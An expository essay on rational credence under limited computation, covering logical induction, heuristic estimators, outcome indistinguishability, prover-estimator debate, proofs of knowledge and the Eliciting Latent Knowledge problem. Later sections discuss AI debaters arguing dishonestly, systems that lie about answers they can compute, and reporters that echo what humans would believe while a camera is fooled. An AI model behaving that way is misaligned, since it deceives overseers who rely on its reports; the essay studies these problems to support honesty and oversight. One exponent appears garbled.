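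The usual defence of the theory, from Bruno de Finetti and others, is that anyone whose credences break its rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.019 that a certain number is prime. They should be willing to sell, for 1.9 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. If the number is prime, a buyer who has tested it gains 98.1 cents without risk.

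This shows only that the buyer knows something the seller doesn't. A bookmaker who had seen tomorrow's weather could also make a certain profit from a person whose credence in rain was 0.3, and we wouldn't call that person irrational. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that de Finetti's test is too strict, since only a logically omniscient reasoner could pass it. Eells and Ian Hacking wanted a weaker test that a limited reasoner could pass.

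### A reasoner limited to trial division

Suppose a reasoner gets a random whole number near 10¹⁰⁰ and can test it only by dividing. To be certain that it is prime, they would have to rule out every prime divisor up to its square root, about 10⁵⁰, which is not feasible. But they can use the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in ln *N* of the whole numbers near a large number *N* is prime.

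1. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁰⁰ is 100 × ln 10, or about 230.3. So the number is prime with probability about 1/230, or 0.43%.
2. The reasoner divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and gets a remainder each time. The fraction of whole numbers that pass all four divisions is 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 = 8/35, or about 22.9%.
3. Every prime near 10¹⁰⁰ passes. All the primes are therefore among the 22.9% of numbers that remain, and the probability rises to 0.434% ÷ 0.2286, or about 1.9%.

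If the number keeps passing, more division raises the probability further. It reaches about 3.6% after division by every prime up to 100, 11% after every prime up to a million, and 21% after every prime up to a trillion. The reasoner had all the digits from the start, so their credence changes only because they have done more computation.

The 1.9% figure is also right only for this reasoner. Someone with an ordinary computer can run a fast primality test in well under a second, and should then have a credence close to 0 or 1.

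### Can a single number have a right credence?

The best argument that 1.9% is well founded is that it matches the frequency of primes. Of the random numbers near 10¹⁰⁰ that pass the four divisions, about one in 53 is prime, so a programmer who expects to test 53 of them to find a prime will be about right on average. Tickets priced at 1.9 cents will break even over many draws. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that fair bets give credences a meaning in mathematics just as they do elsewhere.

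Scoring rules give a similar result. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. On the numbers that remain, a credence of 0.019 averages 0.0186, a credence of 0 averages 0.0190, and a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score hardly separates 0.019 from 0, but a logarithmic score does, because its penalty for assigning probability 0 to a true claim is infinite.

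A critic can object that all of this evidence is about many numbers, while the reasoner has only one. The logician Gottlob Frege thought numbers were poor material for induction because they lack the uniformity found in other fields. MacFie makes the objection precise by pointing out that a trivial program can print the right answer to any single question. MacFie concludes that it makes sense to assess a method of assigning credences over a whole set of questions, but not one credence in isolation.

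The credence then depends on which set the reasoner uses. The same number belongs to the numbers near 10¹⁰⁰, of which 0.43% are prime, and to those not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, of which 1.9% are prime. It also belongs to either the primes or the composites, where the frequency of primes is 1 or 0. A reasonable answer is that the reasoner should use the narrowest set that they know the frequency for and can tell the number belongs to. That rules out 0.43% for someone who has done the four divisions, and 0 and 1 for anyone who can't test the number fully. A doctor has the same problem with a patient who belongs to many groups with different survival rates, and few people conclude that the doctor can't have a reasonable credence.

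A credence of 1.9% is well founded for numbers drawn at random, but not for numbers that someone may have chosen to win the bet. An opponent who can recognise primes can present only primes that pass the four divisions, and anyone who sells tickets at 1.9 cents will then lose every time. MacFie notes that under worst-case scoring, the best policy is to answer 1/2 to everything unless one can solve the problem exactly.

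### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of a Dutch book but limit the bookmaker's computation. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day *n*, ℙₙ(φ), is the reasoner's credence in φ that day. A slow process publishes theorems over time. By day *n*, for instance, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

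A trader is a rule that specifies what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if computing its strategy for day *n* takes a number of steps polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the set of these values across all days is bounded below but not above.

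For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. Every later purchase is a certain gain of 50 cents, so the trader's profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem, ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and together must be worth at least $10.

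A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such a market. The algorithm lists the efficiently computable traders and combines them into one firm, limiting each trader's losses and giving less weight to later traders. On day n, it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1. Since the firm includes a fixed fraction of every trader, no trader can make unlimited profits.

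Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. The algorithm could in principle raise the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lower the price of whatever it wants to sell. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there are prices at which these adjustments stop. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit.

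Two of the results apply directly to claims that take too much computation to settle. The first covers any list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a computer can write out efficiently, however hard they are to prove. The price of φₙ on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced theorems and profit once they were proved. So if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the market comes to price "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" highly long before anyone could finish running the program on *n*.

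The other result covers lists with no pattern that the traders can find. One example is the list of claims, one for each *n*, that the number formed by the first *n* digits of π has a largest prime factor ending in 3. Each claim is easy to write down, but nobody knows a feasible way to settle it when *n* is large. If a quarter of the claims are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless series of them in which a different fraction is true, then the price approaches 25 cents. If it kept falling to 20 cents, a trader could buy only on those days and make an average profit of 5 cents a share.

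The market price has to reflect any cue that traders can use. In the invented factoring test, where the leading digits indicated the right answer 90% of the time, a trader who looked at them would make money from any market that stayed at 50 cents. A market's prices therefore depend on what its traders can compute. Traders who could only divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7 could not profit from a price of 1.9 cents for "this number is prime", but a trader with a fast primality test would buy that claim for every number that was prime.

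Logical induction therefore gives a precise sense in which a credence of 0.25 in an undecided mathematical claim can be better than 0.9. But it is little help in judging any particular credence, so MacFie's objection about single questions remains. The criterion concerns the long run, and a market that satisfies it would still do so if someone replaced its first billion days of prices with nonsense.

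There can't be a general guarantee about how quickly a theorem's price approaches $1, either. Suppose someone could compute, for every theorem and every price below $1, a day after which the theorem stays above that price. They could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search, trying one finite list of prices after another. They describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

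It also takes more computation to set good prices than to exploit bad ones. MacFie cites a result that, unless P = NP, any polynomial-time method of pricing satisfiability questions lets some polynomial-time buyer gain more than a fixed amount on infinitely many input lengths.

### Presuming independence

Mathematicians usually estimate probabilities more simply, by treating quantities as independent unless they have a reason not to. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether this practice can be made precise. They propose a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity from informal arguments about it. Unlike a proof, an informal argument can be undermined by a later one.

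Suppose, for example, that two wires in a logic circuit each carry a 1 on half of all inputs, and a gate outputs 1 only when both do. If we assume the wires are independent, we estimate that the gate outputs 1 on a quarter of inputs. If we then learn that one wire always carries the opposite of the other, our estimate falls to 0.

The same reasoning can answer an old question about credences in mathematics. Kurt Gödel suggested that one could estimate the probability that, for every *n*, there is a nonzero digit between the *n*th and *n*²th decimal digits of π. This probability should approach 1 as people check more values of *n*. George Boolos asked how anyone would calculate it and how many checks it would take to pass 0.999. If the digits behave like independent random digits, five digits would all have to be 0 for the claim to fail at *n* = 3, which has a chance of 1 in 100,000. At *n*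 = 4 the chance is 1 in 100 billion. So the probability is already about 0.99999 once someone has checked *n* = 2.

Trial division shows how the presumption of independence can go wrong. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 require no presumption, since exactly 48 of any 210 consecutive whole numbers are divisible by none of them. But suppose the reasoner could continue through every prime up to 10⁵⁰ and multiplied the fractions in the same way. They would conclude that a number near 10¹⁰⁰ that passed every division was prime with probability about 89%, when in fact it would certainly be prime. Divisibility by large primes isn't independent in the way the calculation presumes, so about 11% fewer numbers remain than it predicts.

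Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. This matters because someone who mentions only the correlations that raise an estimate can make it misleadingly high. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates of some type will usually be too low, it should already have raised them. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition in the long run, since today's price for a sentence approaches the market's expectation of its later price.

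### What looks random to a limited observer

Cryptographers have long defined randomness relative to an observer's computing power. A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient program that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a longer one. If *G* turns *k* random bits into *n* bits, then for every polynomial-time test *D*,

|Pr[*D*(*G*(seed)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(random *n* bits) = 1]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *k*. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and recognise the output easily. No one has proved that such generators exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but most cryptographers assume that they do.

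Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the same idea to measure how much of a dataset a limited observer can learn. They consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the possible data within a time limit *T*. The best program minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data *X* using the program's probabilities. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that the observer can learn. The other term, for that program, is the *time-bounded entropy*, or what remains unpredictable.

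A generator's output has at most *k* bits of ordinary entropy, because the *k*-bit seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers, the output's time-bounded entropy is almost *n* bits, the maximum for an *n*-bit output, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. To such an observer, the output looks like nearly pure noise and contains almost nothing to learn.

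They also define both quantities for predicting answers from questions, so the definitions apply to the factoring test. Suppose the test has 10,000 products, and the smaller prime factor ends in 3 for half of them. The products determine the answers, so by the ordinary measure no uncertainty remains. An observer who can only guess lacks 10,000 bits, one for each question. A cue that is right 90% of the time reduces this to about 4,700 bits. The program that uses the cue beats guessing if it is shorter than the 5,300 bits it saves. If it is also the best program available, its length is the epiplexity. For an observer with enough time to factor, the entropy could fall to zero and the epiplexity could be the length of a factoring program.

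The time limit can be replaced by another restriction, such as a limited class of functions. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the gap between a fixed depth of computation and the variable depth that chain of thought allows may matter in machine learning. An answer could then be noise relative to one forward pass but predictable for the same model once it writes out its steps. (Usable information, a measure that researchers apply to probes, also depends on a limited class of readers.)

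These quantities describe how well the best observer could do within a given limit. A particular network may do worse, so a low time-bounded entropy does not show that the network has found the structure.

### Outcome indistinguishability

A way to judge an individual set of credences comes from Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. A predictor gives each case *i* a probability *p*(*i*). A judge then sees a case together with an outcome, which is either the real one or the result of a coin weighted to come up "yes" with probability *p*(*i*). The predictor passes if, for every judge *A* in a chosen class,

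|Pr[*A* accepts a case with its real outcome] − Pr[*A* accepts a case with a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) sets out the simplest version, in which the judge sees only the case and the outcome. Stronger versions also let the judge see the prediction or the program that made it. Dwork and colleagues note that if the class of judges includes every efficient one, even the most sceptical scientist cannot refute the predictions by observation alone.

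The definition works for mathematical claims even though chance plays no part in whether they are true. For example, a predictor might give each number near 10¹⁰⁰ that isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 a 1.9% chance of being prime. A judge is shown one of these numbers with a label, "prime" or "not prime", which is either the true label or one drawn at random using the predictor's probability. If the judge can only repeat the four divisions, it can't distinguish the two kinds of label.

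A judge that can also divide by 11 has a small advantage because it can reject any multiple of 11 labeled "prime". This combination never occurs with real labels, but it occurs in about 0.17% of cases with simulated ones. The predictor therefore passes if ε is 1% and fails if ε is 0.1%.

A judge that can run a full primality test and accepts only correct labels will accept all the real labels and about 96.3% of the simulated ones, because "not prime" is usually correct. The difference is 3.7 percentage points, so with ε at 5% the constant prediction of 1.9% would pass even against this judge. The tolerance must therefore be small compared with the event's probability.

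A predictor that assigns probability 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one passes the test against any class of judges. Passing against weak judges therefore does not show whether a predictor's probabilities reflect the individual answers or only their overall frequency.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

These ideas matter for getting honest answers from AI systems on questions that people can't check. One proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In the recursive form, one system answers a question and divides its argument into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to attack, and they repeat this until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

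The weakness of this method is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with factoring. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest opponent can run a fast primality test and be practically certain that one of the ten claims is false, but finding which one means finding the factor. If the opponent picks a range at random, it will probably pick a true claim and lose.

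In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate*, the prover still divides its argument into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to them. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It gains in proportion to the error if it is right about the direction, and loses if it is wrong. Each probability is also checked against those the estimator gives in the next round, except the last, which the human judge checks.

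In the factoring case, the estimator can assign probabilities as if exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and each range is equally likely to contain it. Each subclaim, that a given range contains no factor, then has a 90% probability, but the probability that all ten are true is 0, consistent with the primality test. (Treating the ranges as independent would give 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the prover could profit from the inconsistency.) If the prover picks a range, the claim about it is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten, each smaller range has a 1% chance of containing the factor, and the error falls to one point. The prover can't make much money from errors this small.

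In general, the estimator needs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. This is outcome indistinguishability with tests built from the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them whenever one of these tests still detects a difference. Each correction makes progress, so the process has to stop.

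The estimator needs only modestly more computation than the prover if each step has few subclaims. But the bound grows with 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. Nobody can carry out the corrections, because each one requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, and the hope is that training would find one.

The protocol must also let an honest prover win, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, however the errors are related. For example, suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

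An argument that no range contains a factor is much less stable. With ten ranges, a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 10. With a thousand ranges, ρ would be 1,000. An estimator could therefore use the same small doubts against an honest prover whose number was prime. Many mathematical proofs have this problem because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use probabilities for the rest.

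Without stability, the protocol may reject a correct argument, but an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers then joined the project and corrected the theorem by defining stability with the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

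### Honest without being right

The debate theorems are about reaching correct answers, and they guarantee little when the systems can't find one. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes looking for a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, which a system could meet by giving its real best guess.

The agenda offers an "initial guess" at such a definition. A system is honest if no small circuit that can call on the system's own abilities does more than slightly better than chance at telling the cases where the system answers correctly from those where it answers incorrectly. The idea is appealing because a system that lies about things it can work out has the means to detect its own false answers, while a system that is wrong because the question is too hard does not.

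The definition depends heavily on what "chance" means. Suppose the reasoner limited to four divisions gives its best guess, "not prime", for every random number near 10¹⁰⁰. It is right about 99.6% of the time, and no circuit with the same abilities can beat guessing that every answer is correct. But if the test uses equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, a circuit can guess "incorrect" whenever none of the four divisions finds a factor. It then catches every wrong answer and flags only 23% of the right ones, for an accuracy of about 89%. Under that test, the reasoner would count as dishonest for giving its best guess.

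Measuring against the best fixed guess has the opposite fault. If a system could test for primality but always gave the wrong answer, guessing "incorrect" every time would be perfect. No circuit could do better, so the system would pass even though it was lying.

Asking for credences instead of yes-or-no answers avoids both problems. The reasoner reports 0 for multiples of 2, 3, 5 or 7 and 1.9% for other numbers. No judge with the reasoner's abilities can distinguish outcomes drawn from these credences from the real ones. The liar reports 0 for numbers that its own test identifies as prime, so a judge that can use that test will catch it if ε is small enough. This requirement is close to the one the estimator has to meet in a debate.

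Meeting this standard is not enough for belief. Suppose a machine discards multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 and prints "1.9%" for every remaining number. Its reports would satisfy any judge limited to the same divisions, but nothing else the machine does depends on the printed figure. The case for attributing a credence to the machine would be much stronger if it used the figure to decide how many candidates to draw and which bets to accept, and raised it to 2.1% after finding that a number was also not divisible by 11. Soysal's account of belief suggests the same conclusion, because it ties belief to what an agent is ready to act on within its time limit.

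Indistinguishability can therefore show that a credence is well founded for an agent with certain abilities, but not that the agent holds that credence. In the factoring experiment, a probe's reading of 0.9 might be the best estimate anyone could make with the network's resources without being the network's own credence.

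## Knowledge as what an efficient reader could extract

Cryptographers needed a precise test of whether a machine has certain information, because a login system has to tell the owner of a secret key from an impostor. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, dropped the assumption of logical omniscience and treated knowledge as relative to specified computing resources. On their account, a message conveys knowledge only if it gives the result of a computation that the recipient could not feasibly do. A thousand random bits carry a thousand bits of information but no knowledge, since the recipient could have produced such bits by tossing coins. The factors of a 617-digit number convey knowledge even to someone who already has the number.

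### Proofs of knowledge

Proving that a secret exists is different from proving that one has it. *QMA-hardness of Consistency of Local Density Matrices with Applications to Quantum Zero-Knowledge* (Broadbent and Grilo, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who wants to log in to an online service with private credentials. A proof that valid credentials exist does not help the service, which needs to find out whether Alice has them.

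A *proof of knowledge* is a protocol for showing that a program, the prover, knows a *witness* for a public input *u*. A witness is a string that stands in some agreed relation to *u*. If *u* is a composite number, for example, the witness could be one of its prime factors. The prover exchanges messages with another program, the verifier, which then accepts or rejects.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, take "the prover knows a witness" to mean that someone could modify the prover so that it output one. They make this precise with an *extractor*, a program that runs the prover, sends it messages and computes a witness from the replies. Let *p*(*u*) be the probability that the verifier accepts. The *knowledge error* κ(*u*) is, roughly, the probability that a prover could pass without knowing a witness. The protocol is a proof of knowledge with error κ if it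 meets two conditions. Some prover must be able to convince the verifier every time. There must also be a constant *c* and a single extractor that works for every prover and every *u* that has a witness: whenever *p*(*u*) is greater than κ(*u*), the extractor finds a witness in an expected number of steps of at most

|*u*|ᶜ / (*p*(*u*) − κ(*u*)),

where |*u*| is the length of *u*. The extractor therefore gets much more time with a prover that passes only slightly more often than luck would allow.

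The definition puts no limit on the prover's own computation. Bellare and Goldreich point out that under their definition, a machine with unlimited power may know facts that nobody could deduce even in double exponential time. They reject the view of some earlier writers that it makes no sense to talk about such a machine's knowledge. So a machine can know something that no efficient method could compute from the public input, as long as an efficient program could extract it from the machine. Cryptographers still use the definition almost unchanged. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov et al., 2026) applies it to a protocol in which the prover shows that it knows a proof that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, without revealing the proof.

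### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Schnorr (1991), in *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, describes a protocol that is short enough to work through by hand. In a small version, all the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2048 = 89 × 23 + 1, so exponents matter only modulo 11. The prover's secret is *x* = 7. The public number is *y* = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. (Schnorr publishes the inverse of this number, which only changes some signs.)

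1. The prover picks a random number *r* from 0 to 10, in this case 3, and sends *t* = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge *c* from 0 to 10.
3. The prover replies with *s* = *r* + *cx*, modulo 11.
4. The verifier accepts if 2ˢ equals *t* × *y*ᶜ, modulo 23.

If the challenge is 2, the reply is 3 + 14 = 17, or 6 modulo 11. The verifier finds that 2⁶ = 64 and 8 × 13² = 1352 both leave a remainder of 18, and accepts.

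To get one more reply, the extractor returns the prover to the state it was in just after sending 8, and sends the challenge 5 instead. Since *r* is still 3, the prover replies with 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11. The extractor now has two equations, 6 = *r* + 2*x* and 5 = *r* + 5*x*. Subtracting the second from the first removes *r*, so *x* = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3). Modulo 11, −3 is the same as 8, and 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1, so *x* = 7.

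One exchange is no evidence that the prover knows the secret. Anyone can produce the sequence 8, 2, 6 without knowing 7, by choosing 2 and 6 first and then computing 2⁶/13², which is 8 modulo 23. An impostor could do this in advance, send 8, and hope that the challenge is 2. This works one time in 11, so the knowledge error κ is 1/11. If the prover passes half the time, the extractor may take up to about 2.4 × |*u*|ᶜ steps; if it passes 10% of the time, the limit is 110 × |*u*|ᶜ. Bellare and Goldreich prove that repeating the protocol *m* times reduces the error to about κᵐ, so an impostor would survive ten rounds about once in 26 billion attempts.

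With numbers this small, extracting 7 from the prover is no evidence that the prover knew it, since anyone could find it by trying all 11 exponents. Extraction is evidence of the prover's knowledge only if the extractor could not have found the secret without the prover. Schnorr recommended using at least 2¹⁴⁰ possible exponents, so that the best methods known in 1991 would need at least 2⁷² steps to find the secret from the public number.

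Even the formal definition allows extraction by brute force when the prover rarely succeeds. Suppose a search of the public input finds a witness in *T* steps. Bellare and Goldreich state that a knowledge error below 1/(2*T*) can then count as zero. A prover that passes less than once in *T* attempts gives the extractor more than *T* steps, which is enough to find the witness by search without using the prover.

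### Rewinding, and how a probe differs from an extractor

A lecture from Stanford explains that the extractor can rewind the prover, while the verifier is in a live conversation. Rewinding lets the extractor get two replies for the same *r*, which together reveal the secret. The verifier gets only one reply for each *r* before the prover picks a new one. A verifier who chooses challenges at random learns nothing from these replies, because they could have made up equally good ones themselves.

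*Classical proofs of quantum knowledge* (Vidick and Zhang, 2020) summarises the standard definition, which includes the ability to rewind the prover. Rewinding is a problem when the prover is a quantum computer, since measuring a quantum state usually disturbs it, as Broadbent and Grilo note. A neural network on an ordinary computer is easy to rewind, because a researcher can save the activations after the network has read a number and continue from that point repeatedly, with a different question each time.

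Like an extractor, a probe is a separate program that needs fairly little compute and uses a machine to obtain information. But a probe reads the machine's internal state, whereas Bellare and Goldreich deny the extractor the prover's private inputs and random choices, because they want to capture only the knowledge that the prover demonstrates in the conversation. Access to the internal state helps a probe find things that would never appear in the network's output.

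The extractor's advantage is that its output can be checked. Anyone can confirm that 2⁷ leaves a remainder of 13, but checking a probe's prediction that a prime factor ends in 3 requires knowing the factor. A set of probes that gave every digit of the smaller prime would be much closer to an extractor, since a single division would confirm the result. It would also be much better evidence that the network had the factor, because no known method could get all those digits from the input with so little computation.

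Schnorr's extractor also comes with a proof that it works on any prover that passes verification often enough, however the prover is built. A researcher who fits a probe to one network using labelled examples has no comparable guarantee that the probe detects what the labels were meant to capture.

### The vault and its camera

Labels become a serious problem when people can't tell which answers are right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos do.

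Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond after putting a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the picture and the tampering somewhere, so it seems to know that the camera no longer shows the room. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a system to report such facts.

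The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A reporter is in effect a probe, possibly a large one. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also be right in cases where they are unsure. The experimenter in the factoring test has an easier task, because they can label even the hardest questions.

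Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. To explain the two, they suppose that the predictor and the people each model the world as variables connected by probabilities. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables that correspond to the human concept and reports their values. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator can search those points for the diamond. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

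The translator and the simulator give the same answers on cases that people understand, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the labelers make any mistakes, the simulator fits the data better than the translator because it reproduces them. When a thief fools the camera, the translator outputs that the diamond is gone, while the simulator outputs that it is safe.

Better labels rule out some reporters that imitate people, but not all. The person who operates the vault could secretly tamper with it and then label the video, since they know what they did. A reporter that imitated a casual observer would get some of these labels wrong. But one that imitated a person who checked for every trick people could think of would fit the labels and still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understood.

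### Why simple or fast reporters may still be simulators

Penalising complicated reporters during training favours the translator only if it is simpler than the simulator. The translator needs a rule for finding each concept in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues argue that the human model has a fixed size, but that there is no obvious limit to how complicated translation can become. If the predictor represents atoms or fields instead of objects, the translator needs elaborate rules to identify which patterns amount to a diamond. The simulator is therefore the simpler reporter when the predictor is different enough from people.

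Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar difficulty. The simulator has to work out a whole scene from the video, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to examine a great many of them, and the simulator's running time might not grow at all as the predictor gets larger.

Christiano and colleagues think there is more hope here, because some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are infeasible for any simulator. But decryption would probably be infeasible for the predictor and the translator too, so it would give neither reporter an advantage. The training data would need questions that are hard to answer from the video, that the predictor has nevertheless answered, and that people can label. Questions about the factors of a number are hard to answer, and people can label them if they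 chose the primes in advance, but as far as anyone knows, the predictor has not answered them.

Another idea is to favour reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's computation, before it predicts what the camera will show. This can fail because what people will believe is sometimes settled before the facts are. Imagine a thief who disables the camera first, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, though the thief has not yet decided whether to take it. A reporter that only predicts what people will think can then stop earlier than one that reports whether the diamond is safe.

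In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. One winning proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes slightly. A simulator's answers would do this when a theft became just too quick for the camera to catch. But the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, and inserting the word "not" would then change the state only slightly while greatly changing its meaning.

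Other entrants suggested rejecting any reporter that someone could easily convert into a predictor of human behaviour. The center replied that a simulator could be *obfuscated*, meaning scrambled so that it still works but nobody can adapt it to another purpose. Cryptographers think it plausible that programs can be scrambled this thoroughly.

Many of these counterexamples deliberately assume that the simulator is simpler and faster than the translator, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. The counterexamples give good reason to doubt that simplicity or speed guarantees an honest reporter, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a simulator.

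### Three levels of knowledge

A reporter is supposed to pass on what the predictor knows, so the problem also needs a definition of knowledge. Abram Demski, who won one of the prizes, distinguishes three levels, from 3 (the broadest) to 1 (the narrowest).

At level 3, a model knows whatever anyone could infer from its internal state with unlimited computation. A model whose state shows how a row of dominoes is set up counts as knowing how they will fall. It also counts as knowing the factors of any number it has read. This is logical omniscience again, and a reporter could not pass on everything the model knows at this level.

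Level 2 covers only what someone could efficiently compute from the model's state. Demski illustrates this with an imaginary book that explains SuperSort, a sorting method faster than any real one. Someone who owns the book knows how to write SuperSort in a practical sense, since they can look it up when they need to speed up a program. Someone who owns only an encrypted copy, without the key, would have to use another method, even though their copy may contain the same information.

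Level 1 requires the model to know what it knows. Demski imagines a person who thinks that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions about water are all correct. A slightly different version of this person could give the standard chemical account, so the person may know that account at level 2 without knowing that they know it. This matters for deception because a system can deceive someone about a fact only if it knows that it could report the truth. Demski has no formal definition of level 1.

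### L-knowledge

For level 2, Demski offers a provisional definition called *L-knowledge*. Let *X* be something that is either true or false in each situation the model might face. A program reads the model's *execution trace*, a complete record of its computation in that situation, and outputs two bits. The first says whether the program can decide *X* in this case. If it can, the second gives the answer, which must always be correct. If *K* is the program's length in bits and *T* is its running time, the model has L-knowledge of *X* in a given situation when the first bit is "yes" and

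*K* + log *T* < L.

The opt-out bit lets a model know something in some situations and not in others. Without it, the program would have to be right in every situation. Requiring the program to be right only in the situation at hand would make knowledge far too easy to attain, since for any single question some trivial program gives the right answer.

The sum *K* + log *T* comes from the theory of search. Someone could look for a good program by running all programs at once, giving each one half as much time as a program one bit shorter. A program of length *K* that needs *T* steps would then finish after about 2ᴷ × *T* total steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is *K* + log *T*. One more bit of length therefore adds as much to the sum as doubling the running time.

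### Testing the definition with numbers

Demski does not put numbers into the definition, but factoring gives an easy example. Suppose a network reads a 200-bit number and makes no attempt to factor it. The execution trace includes the input, so a program that reads the trace can find the smallest factor by trial division. It needs at most about 2¹⁰⁰ divisions to reach the number's square root, which could take forty trillion years at a billion divisions a second. But log₂ 2¹⁰⁰ is only 100, so if the program is 1,000 bits long, its score is 1,000 + 100 = 1,100.

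A typical probe scores much worse. The table compares trial division with a linear probe on a layer of 10,000 activations, with 8-bit weights. It counts each arithmetic operation as one step.

| Program | *K* (bits) | log *T* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division, 200-bit number | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Trial division, 617-digit number | 1,000 | 1,023 | 2,023 |
| Linear probe with 10,000 weights | 80,000 | 14 | 80,014 |

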